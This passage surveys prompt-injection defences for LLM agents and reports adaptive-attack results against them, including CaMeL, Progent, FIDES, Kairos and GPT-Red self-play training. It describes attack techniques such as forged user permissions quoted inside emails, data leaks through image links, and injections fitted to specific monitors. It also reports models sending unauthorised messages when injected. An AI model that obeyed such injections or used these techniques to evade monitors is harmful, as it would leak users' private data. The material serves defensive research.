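Few developers will build an interpreter or run a solver. In June 2025 Willison offered a simpler test, which is to check whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He called this combination the lethal trifecta. An agent with all three can read private data, receive an attacker's instruction to steal it, and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. The email assistant has all three, and it would be much safer if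 it could only display summaries.

External communication, the third part of the trifecta, includes more than tools for sending mail. Willison pointed out in 2023 that an assistant can also leak data by displaying an image from the web, because the user's software requests the image from an address that may contain her private text. A link can leak data in a similar way if she clicks on it. A developer who removes the mail tool but still lets the assistant display web images has therefore not removed external communication.

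Meta published a related rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, traces it partly to the trifecta and partly to an older rule from Google's Chrome team. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three requires human supervision. The third property is broader than external communication, its counterpart in Willison's trifecta, so the rule also covers an agent that could delete files without sending anything out.

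Neither rule is a complete test of safety. An agent with no private data that reads product reviews and publishes a buyer's guide satisfies the Rule of Two, but a hostile review could still make it publish something false. The rules are also blunt, because many useful assistants need all three properties. But a developer can apply them in a minute, before writing any code, and they don't depend on how the attack is worded.

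*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) describes a set of designs that fall between these rules and a full system like CaMeL, and applies them to ten kinds of agent, from a simple operating-system assistant to a software engineering agent. In the most restrictive design, the model chooses one action from a fixed list and never reads the result. In another, the model commits to a plan before it reads untrusted data, so the data can affect the contents of an email but not whether the agent sends one. The set also includes the two-model pattern. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models, so developers should deliberately limit what their agents can do.

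### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL's developers write that their design "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later researchers who ran it agree that it resists the attacks but found that it completed few of the legitimate tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the published code of CaMeL and Progent on the same 97 legitimate tasks and 629 attack cases. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison. The table shows their results beside the developers' own, which used GPT-4o.

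| System | Tested by | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0% | 29.9% |
| CaMeL | Hempel and colleagues | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 0% | 50.0% |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 1.0% | Close to the undefended agent |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | At least 3.2% | 60.8% |
| Progent | Hempel and colleagues | 5.4% | 82.1% |

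The figure for FIDES is the average over AgentDojo's four areas, and the undefended agent averaged 84.3% in the same experiment. *SecureClaw* had to adapt both systems to its test setup, which may have reduced the number of tasks they completed. The experiments also differ in other ways, so comparisons within one paper are the most reliable. In both papers that tested CaMeL and Progent together, CaMeL let through fewer attacks than Progent but completed roughly half as many tasks.

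*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks against Progent, whereas Hempel and colleagues measured a 5.4% attack success rate. The difference suggests that Progent's protection depends a good deal on the policies and models it runs with. In the *Bounded Agents* results, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack. CaMeL's results vary less in attack success and more in utility.

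AgentDojo may also make these designs look more useful than they are, because many of its tasks have steps that an agent can plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more open-ended tasks, and its GPT-4o agent completed far fewer of them with every defence tested than with no defence. Hempel and colleagues also found that agents complete almost no open-ended work when a defence makes them fix their plan in advance. For example, an agent asked to find out why a test fails can't list its steps before it has read the error message.

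### Who writes the policy

The enforcement in these systems has coverage, in the sense used earlier, but people still have to decide which sources are trusted, who may read what, and which tools have consequences. A mistake in any of these decisions can let attacks through or stop legitimate work.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) gives a small example of an over-strict policy. It tested a banking agent with and without a list of approved payees, running 20 combinations of task and attack on each of two recent models. Without attacks, the list reduced task completion from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models already resisted the one attack design tested, so the attack success rate was zero with or without the list, though the list might have helped against a harder attack.

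Having a model write the policy saves labour. When Shi and colleagues tried different policy models in Progent, the attack success rate stayed below 5% with all of them and fell to 1% with the best. If that pattern continues, better models will write tighter policies without anyone redesigning the system, whereas hand-written rules don't improve with the models. An attacker also can't influence a policy drafted from the user's request alone, because the model hasn't yet read any untrusted text. The policy may still be wrong, and nobody can prove that it isn't.

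A policy model that reads tool results is again partly exposed to prompt injection. Hempel and colleagues limit the effects with a monitor called Kairos, which runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. This includes the actions of any script the agent writes, which a monitor that only checks tool calls would miss. An operator writes a policy listing trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations. Most cases are decided by this policy, and the rest by a language model.

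Kairos can also delay a decision. Suppose a guide on the web tells a coding agent to install a hook, a small program that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so the policy can neither approve nor refuse the installation outright. Kairos lets the agent install the hook in a temporary copy of the files and continue working. When the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, the policy blocks the request, and the judging model now has good evidence for discarding the hook.

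On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of legitimate tasks, about the same as without a defence. Replacing the judging model with a rule that refused every doubtful action roughly halved completion, to 42.7%, and hardly changed attack success. The design guarantees only that nothing leaves the virtual machine unless the monitor releases it. Whether the monitor releases the right things depends on the operator's policy and on a model that reads the attacker's text.

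FIDES enforces the same rules whichever model does the planning, so a better planner can also complete more tasks without weakening them. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Many of GPT-4o's failures occurred because it confused variable names or made an unnecessary call that brought untrusted data into the conversation, and o1 handled the variables better.

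This improvement has a limit. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent has yet to read. They expect a perfect planner under their policies to complete every task whose actions don't depend on such data. Those make up 95% of office tasks and 90% of travel tasks, but only about 56% of banking tasks and 57% of Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES already completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, so a better model has little left to gain there. Many of the other banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. More compute can't fix that, but a policy that accepts short, restricted answers from the quarantined model might recover some of these tasks.

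### When obeying the email is the task

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the action open. A request may specify everything ("pay this person £50"), leave out a detail ("pay the bill in this file"), or leave the whole action to text the agent reads ("do what the landlord's email asks"), and the last kind was the most vulnerable. Defences that restrict actions need a clear statement of what the agent should do, but people often use an assistant to avoid spelling that out.

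Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn this into a general objection. They reject the idea that prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in data. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department approved it. The right response depends on whether she did, but a system that ignores all the email's claims will refuse the refund even if she did.

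Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. The relevant facts are who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what kind it is, and under what conditions it may pass. A laboratory may properly send a patient's test results to her doctor but not to her employer, even though the text is the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply this theory to an agent's actions. In their account, an attacker succeeds by misrepresenting one of these facts, for example by falsely claiming that the user consented.

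The central argument rests on two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, she didn't and an attacker wrote the same email. If the agent can't verify the claim, it must issue the refund with the same probability p in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. A more intelligent model doesn't help, because the information it needs is missing.

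The mathematics is sound, but the theorem applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and add that whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. The assistant can tell the two situations apart if it can look up the refund in the company's expenses system, check a cryptographic signature on the approval, or ask the user. They predict that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

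In their experiments, current models judged such claims poorly. In one experiment, a user asked only for a summary of her mail, and an attacking model repeatedly revised an email until the assistant sent a reply. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had replied to only 0.67% of the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it inside the email. In its reasoning, the assistant then treated the forged permission as something she had said.

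Known trust labels should protect against this attack, because a forged quotation inside a stranger's email gets the email's untrusted label, however convincing it is. FIDES's policy for consequential actions would then stop the assistant from sending a reply based on the quotation. Progent would probably block the call too, since a policy drafted from a request for a summary wouldn't need to include permission to send. The 96.7% figure comes from experiments in which the models made the decision themselves, so it is weak evidence about systems in which separate code makes it.

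This reply gives up some utility, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would point out, because the assistant also ignores a genuine forwarded permission, at least until the user confirms it. That may be acceptable for a refund, because a company wouldn't normally want a payment to depend on a sentence in an email, and its expenses system can provide a trusted record of the approval. It is less acceptable for the many small arrangements, such as moving a lunch, that people make by email and don't record anywhere else.

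The assumption about labels also needs examination. Costa and colleagues suggest that a mail server can authenticate a sender's address, which would justify labelling that field as trusted, but authentication wouldn't establish that the sender is telling the truth or has authority over the matter. They also mention relabelling an untrusted document as trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, and warn that relying on such classifiers could weaken the guarantee. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results support that warning. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard did little better than chance at detecting emails that falsely claimed authority, because those emails contained none of the usual vocabulary of an attack.

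Even a correct label can be too coarse. In another experiment, a colleague inside the company forwarded an outsider's email and made two requests. The user had authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, such as confirming a deal with the outsider. Nothing was forged. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Labelling everything from this colleague as trusted would have allowed the message every time. When the user stated that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2. A monitor could enforce the same requirement as a rule on the sending tool and block the remaining 12%, provided the user had thought of it beforehand.

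## Attacks fitted to each defence, and which defences held

Progent's 1.0% and FIDES's zero both come from static tests, as do most of the figures that designers publish for filters and fine-tuned models. A static test averages over a fixed list of attacks. If s(a) is the share of cases in which attack a succeeds, and A is the list, the test measures

static ASR = average of s(a) over all a in A.

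A real attacker can write texts that aren't on the list and needs only one that works well, so the figure that matters for security is

worst-case ASR = maximum of s(a) over every text a that the attacker could write.

A system's average and worst-case performance can differ widely, as they did for the Go program KataGo. Nobody can try every text, so researchers search for strong attacks and treat the best result as a lower bound on how well an attack can do. A successful search proves that the defence is weak, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search was poor. Anderson raised the same problem about failed break-in attempts in 1972.

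A low attack success rate on a static test may not be due to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack against GPT-5 Mini with no defence added, and it never succeeded, so almost any defence would have scored zero on that model. When they searched for better wordings, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

Researchers working on image classifiers had learned this lesson by 2018, when attacks designed for each defence broke most of a group of recent defences. Ma and colleagues describe a 2020 study that broke thirteen more, even though the designers of those defences had already run their own adaptive tests.

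### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences:

- **Changes to the prompt:** spotlighting, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO, which optimises a protective prompt against jailbreaks.
- **Training on known attacks:** StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, which is aimed at jailbreaks.
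- **Filters:** Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel and MELON, which rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Their attacks all repeat one loop, in which the attacker proposes texts, scores how well each works, and uses the best to propose more. Gradient methods use the model's weights to estimate which replacement tokens would make the desired output more likely. The researchers consider these methods unreliable on language models and used them only against RPO. In their reinforcement learning attack, an attacking model makes five attempts per session and sees the result of each. It has 32 sessions per case, and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well.

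The search attack doesn't change the attacking model's weights. One language model rewrites earlier attempts, another comments on the results and scores them from 1 to 10, and a database keeps attempts that are both strong and varied. The search was limited to 800 queries per case. Finally, more than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, typing injections into a web page and watching how the agent reacted. The attacks were deliberately given ample computation, because the aim was to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

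The table gives the results of the search attack on AgentDojo. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the underlying model in every row except the last, because Meta SecAlign is itself a model.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack | Median queries to first success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
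| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The original papers mostly reported near-zero attack success rates, such as 2% for Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it.

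The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the data and not from the user. On Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked. With access to MELON's paper and code, it soon found injections that requested the harmful action only while the agent was working on the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

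The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in 98% of cases against RPO. So the learned defences did no better than the hand-written prompts. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance also failed, and only training on attacks generated during training gave meaningful robustness.

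In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search attack covered, at least one human participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the search tried once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The contest's success rates are weak evidence of the relative strength of defences, because the contest had no control over who attempted each challenge or how hard they tried. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 29% of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 44% against the same agent with spotlighting, though spotlighting probably doesn't help attackers.

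Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences don't make a model more robust. Their GPT-5 Mini results don't fully fit this conclusion, because spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. But separate runs of the search vary a lot, and the researchers expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They also warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they tested each defence as its original paper did and chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

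### What StruQ and SecAlign cost in utility

Five months earlier, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, had questioned the designers' other claim, that their defences kept the model useful. *StruQ* (2024) reports little or no loss of utility, and *SecAlign* (2024) reports high utility. Both rely on a win rate, the share of prompts for which a judging model prefers the defended model's answer to a reference model's.

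The reference was an older OpenAI model, davinci003. The defended and undefended models can beat it about equally often even when one is clearly worse, so this test can miss a loss in quality. Jia and colleagues therefore compared the defended versions of Llama 3 directly with the original. Two equally good models would each win about half the time, but StruQ's version won 21.6% of the comparisons and SecAlign's won 36.4%.

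They also scored the models on tasks with known answers. The table gives average scores out of 1, and then how well the models carried out injected tasks when a program had optimised the injection.

| Model | Seven language tasks | Exam questions | Optimised attack | Optimised attack fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
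| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The attack columns cover only 50 cases, all from the language tasks. On 25 cases built from exam questions, SecAlign did much worse, at 0.72 against the ordinary optimised attack and 0.88 against the fitted one. StruQ's own paper had already reported that an optimised attack succeeded 58% of the time against one model. Earlier tests of both defences had mostly used one injected instruction, to print a fixed word, and a model can learn to ignore that instruction without learning much else.

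The researchers tailored the attack by imitating the reserved tokens that separate instructions from data. Software strips those tokens out of incoming text, so the attacker substitutes the ordinary tokens that the model represents most similarly. This strengthened the optimised attack, but a hand-written attack using the same trick did slightly worse against SecAlign than the standard version. An adaptive attack is therefore not necessarily a strong test of a defence.

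The same evaluation found that AUC, a popular measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text, can hide serious failures. On the exam questions, a detector named Attention Tracker had a perfect AUC of 1.00 and still missed 69% of the attacks. It scored every attack as more suspicious than any harmless text, but its threshold for flagging text was in the wrong place.

### A filter for a secret known in advance

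Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs. These designs fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Other researchers have since run adaptive tests on defences enforced by code outside the model.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, such as an authentication token, into a model's system prompt. An attacking model tried to extract them through direct injection, sending messages as a user. It sent ten attacks per round, kept the five that scored best and rewrote them for the next round. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and target, with its safety filters off. The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks.

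An input filter that combined hand-written patterns with a classifier broke first, in round 39. Prohibitions in the system prompt lasted until round 49 and delimiters until round 84. Telling the model that the system prompt had priority over the user lasted 247 rounds, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. This last defence had looked nearly perfect after 25 rounds, when the worst leak was a fragment of its instructions.

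Only the two configurations with an output filter had no leaks. This filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. In three runs of 500 rounds for each configuration, it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

People wrote both filters by hand, so hand-crafting can't explain why the input filter failed and the output filter held. The input filter's patterns describe attacks, and an attacker can always find another way to ask. The output filter's rule describes what the developer wants to protect, in this case a short list of known strings. The code only has to compare strings, because the token is the same however the attacker persuades the model to print it.

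The test could hardly have given any other result. Like the filter, the scorer looked for exact text from the system prompt, so the filter would have blocked practically any reply that the scorer could have counted as a leak. If the model had printed the token backwards or spelled it out with spaces, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak, but the attacker would have had the secret. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and paraphrased leaks. The attacker also used the scores to choose which attempts to develop, and scores that were always zero did little to steer it towards an encoded leak.

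The result is therefore good evidence that the filter stops verbatim copies, but it shows almost nothing about how well the filter handles altered ones. A developer could add rules for reversed text, Base64 and so on, but the list would be endless, which is also why the input filter failed. It is safer to keep the secret out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend, and let separate software use it for the model.

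The study's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is also a little too strong. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest leak score was 0.10. A single secret repeated verbatim would have scored 0.30, so none of the attacks extracted one. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

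For the email assistant, an output filter could protect a password but not the dentist's message, because a reply could tell a stranger that the user will be out on Thursday afternoon without repeating any of the message's phrases.

### Progent under an adaptive attack

A policy on tool calls doesn't need to recognise private text. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo areas against all the injected tasks in that area, and repeated everything three times.

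An adaptive attack targeted Progent's policy model, which can add permissions after reading tool results. The injection presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step.

| Area | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

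The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording, meant to reassure the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. They say the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They used one weak model and one attack template, and didn't try an optimised attack or one that used only permitted tools. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, is building its own tools on the same principle.

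The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow their injections even without a defence. Across the other two areas, the average attack success rate is 38.7% without Progent, 6.4% with it and 4.0% with it under the adaptive attack. In banking, the adaptive attack nearly doubled the success rate, raising it by 1.8 points. The researchers dismiss this rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than both deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3). With three runs, it may still be chance.

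Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. It maintained utility when Shi and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, so much of the drop in completed tasks may come from having a small model write the policies.

A stronger search has found a weakness in roughly the place where Narisetty and colleagues looked. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents a defence called CoDA. Its designers attacked it with up to 100 queries per scenario, revising the injection after each failure. No attack succeeded when the policies were known to be correct. When a language model chose the policy, the attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios, more than static attacks did, and in none of the scenarios in the other three areas.

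### Giving every defence the same attacker

Meta SecAlign's 96% and Progent's 2.6% come from different tests, so the roughly 37-fold gap doesn't measure how much better restrictions outside the model are. The first figure comes from a search with up to 800 queries per case, and the second from one fixed template on a model that often failed to carry out attacks anyway. *AgentSecBench* (2026) states that a comparison isn't meaningful if one defence faces a stronger attack than another.

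Ma and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They tested ten defences, including prompts, filters and restrictions on actions, against the same attacker, a language model that had six rounds for each target. In each round, it wrote a new injection based on which earlier ones had worked, then received the new one's success rate. It was not told which defence was in use.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. Its success rate against PIGuard was 28.0%, up from zero for the fixed attack, and its rate against DataFilter, another filter, was 33.4%, up from 12.6%. It succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, no more often than the fixed attack. Its rate against DRIFT, which derives a plan and rules from the user's request, was 6.4%, up from 2.6%. DRIFT also uses a model to judge whether instructions in the data conflict with the task,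 and Ma and colleagues found that their attack generally worked better on defences with such a component.

CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models tested. Progent reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points, while PIGuard and Protect AI cut the number of tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half. On this evidence, the defences that restrict actions gave better security than the filters.

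That advantage may depend on the agent having well-defined tools. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested agents that do everything through a command line, where reading a file, installing a package and contacting a server are all calls to the same tool. A rule that permits or forbids a whole tool is little use in that setting. Their adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL's controls didn't measurably reduce attack success, whereas stronger warnings in the prompt reduced it from 58.2% to 14.3%. The test used prepared attack scenarios that weren't fitted to the warnings, and the researchers limit the result to their own adaptations.

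Treating the defences equally also doesn't make a test hard. Six revisions are few, and none of these studies ran an 800-query search or a 500-person contest against Progent or CaMeL. The tests mostly count harmful actions, which favours defences that restrict actions.

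## Adding compute to the defence: longer reasoning, adversarial training and self-play

The fine-tuned models that Nasr and colleagues broke were trained on a few fixed attack designs. A developer could use far more compute to resist attacks, either by letting the model reason for longer each time it runs or by training it against stronger and more varied attacks.

### Longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested longer reasoning on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them about the attacks. They changed only the amount of reasoning they asked for, then counted how often each attack succeeded.

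Many of the tests used arithmetic and harder maths problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything inside a marked block, and the attacker could write anything there except the marker that closed the block. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. These tasks are artificial, but it is clear whether an attack has succeeded.

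One attack filled the block with worked examples that all gave the wrong kind of answer. Adding examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also helped against an attacking model that could revise its text up to 25 times.

Another test was closer to the email assistant's situation. The model received a question and a web page that contained both the answer and injected instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. But the attacker could vary only the number of injected instructions on the page, so this was closer to a static test than to a determined attack.

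Forty human testers also tried to jailbreak o1-preview into breaking its content policies, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the attempts needed is a much weaker result than the near-zero attack success rates on the maths problems.

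Zaremba and colleagues found several cases where longer reasoning helped little or not at all:

- **Ambiguous policies.** An attacker could often reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. This worked within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't close its loopholes.
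- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** A prompt that human testers had found made o1-mini reason less, and attacks then succeeded more often. o1-preview resisted it better. A monitor could at least notice that the reasoning was unusually short.
- **Unproductive reasoning.** Sometimes a model got stuck in long, useless loops. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases than in typical ones.
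- **Soft tokens.** These are inputs that an attacker optimises directly as lists of numbers, which ordinary users of a commercial model can't do. More reasoning usually helped, but enough soft tokens still defeated the model.

The paper also sets out four conditions for a safe response. The model has to separate the parts of its input, developers have to write adequate rules, and the model has to know those rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules, but much of the difficulty in defending against prompt injection is separating the parts of the input. If a model mistakes a stranger's text for its own reasoning, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, extra time may just let it build on that mistake.

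Visible reasoning creates another risk. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also resist attacks better when software makes them reason for longer. But when an attacker could access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. For example, an assistant that displays its reasoning could leak a password there even if its final answer doesn't contain it, and the longer the reasoning, the more places the password could appear.

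According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), longer reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. It therefore helps most with models that are already robust, for instance because of adversarial training. Differences in model size didn't explain the results. If the paper is right, adversarial training also makes later reasoning more useful.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

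Attackers can also use more compute. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) examines whether attackers or defenders benefit more from it. Without adversarial training, larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so. Using more compute for attacks, however, steadily raised their success rate.

Adversarial training improved the defence, but when a developer doubled the compute used for it, an attacker could regain the same success rate by less than doubling their own. If both sides keep doubling their compute, the attacker's success rate therefore gradually rises. However, adversarial training worked better on larger models, so Howe and colleagues thought that defenders might eventually gain the advantage. Their largest models were far smaller than today's commercial ones, and the trend could have changed since.

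Google tried repeated adversarial training on Gemini, a commercial model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, describes automated attacks that the company ran continuously against successive versions of the model. The attacks revised their injections based on the model's responses. Google then trained Gemini on injections from such attacks, teaching it to ignore them and continue with the user's task.

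This was a form of adversarial training, but it left large gaps. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues later succeeded in every AgentDojo case they tried against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence. Wallace and colleagues group the Google paper with earlier work in which the attackers were either untrained or trained on narrow goals in a few environments.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

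An attacking model can produce thousands of injections that are all variations on one trick. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* when they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. Once the attacker found wording that worked, it kept producing similar text, because trying something new usually earned a lower reward.

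Adding generated injections to the training examples of a small model, Qwen3-4B, made it slightly worse at resisting unfamiliar attacks. The generated attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of a family of attacks left out of the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

A method called RETA rewards the attacker for variety as well as success. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, such as pretending that the current task has finished or presenting the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list. Software converts these descriptions into lists of numbers and finds a small set of common elements that can be combined to reproduce them. The attacker earns a larger bonus when those elements can't closely reproduce the description of a new injection. The software rebuilds the set every 50 training steps, so a successful new strategy soon becomes familiar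 and earns a smaller bonus.

RETA then trains the defending model on the successful attacks. It rewards the model for rejecting the injected task, completing the user's task, and following two reasoning steps before each action. The model must identify any text in the latest tool result meant to redirect it, and it must justify its next tool calls from the user's request alone, which the attacker can't change by rewording the injection. When the email assistant reads an instruction to forward the dentist's message, for example, it should reason that forwarding mail isn't part of summarising the inbox.

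The researchers tested the effect of this reasoning separately, before building the full system. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo.

| Training | ASR, unseen fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive search | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Attack examples | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Attack examples with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

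Reasoning improved both security and utility, though the model still completed fewer tasks than before any defensive training. The full version of RETA did much better against adaptive attacks. Six kinds of attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates for the two models tested were 2.92% and 3.75%. Each attack was tested on only 40 cases per model, so these averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 tests. Both models are small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

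Like CaMeL and FIDES, RETA has trouble when the user asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord's email requests, because its rule requires every action to follow from the user's request alone.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI took adversarial training much further in July 2026 with GPT-Red, the attacking model, which it trained alongside several defending models. This is a form of self-play, like the training of Go programs, except that the attacker and defender have different tasks.

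Suppose a defender has to summarise an inbox in one training exercise. The software gives GPT-Red an email it may edit and a goal, such as making the defender send a password to an outside address. GPT-Red sees only limited information, typically the user's latest message and the original email. It writes an injection in a file and uses a tool to try it on the defender. The tool may return the defender's full response, comments from judging models, and the probabilities the defender assigned to its own tokens. GPT-Red can revise the injection many times, or write a program that tests dozens of variations at once.

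When GPT-Red submits its final version, ordinary code and language models check that the attack is legitimate. An attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't control earns nothing. Otherwise the software puts the injection into the email and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the summary, so it can't do well by refusing to read email. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, and another exercise begins.

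Wallace and colleagues report that the attacker's success rate fell whenever a defender learned to resist a type of attack, then rose again when the attacker found another. Early attacks included simple attempts to override the system message, while later ones included forged reasoning, which is more complicated.

A smaller experiment gives good evidence that training the attacker matters. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of opponent: a fixed attacking model, the same kind of model with access to the testing tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest at resisting direct injections outside its training, and ended with the highest resistance.

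Early versions of GPT-Red, like the attacker in the RETA experiments, often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they had only one defender to beat. OpenAI solved this by using many defenders with different strengths. In one run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that GPT-Red found for one model often failed against the others, so it had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. GPT-Red gets much of its variety from having more opponents, while RETA needs a dictionary of strategies to encourage variety.

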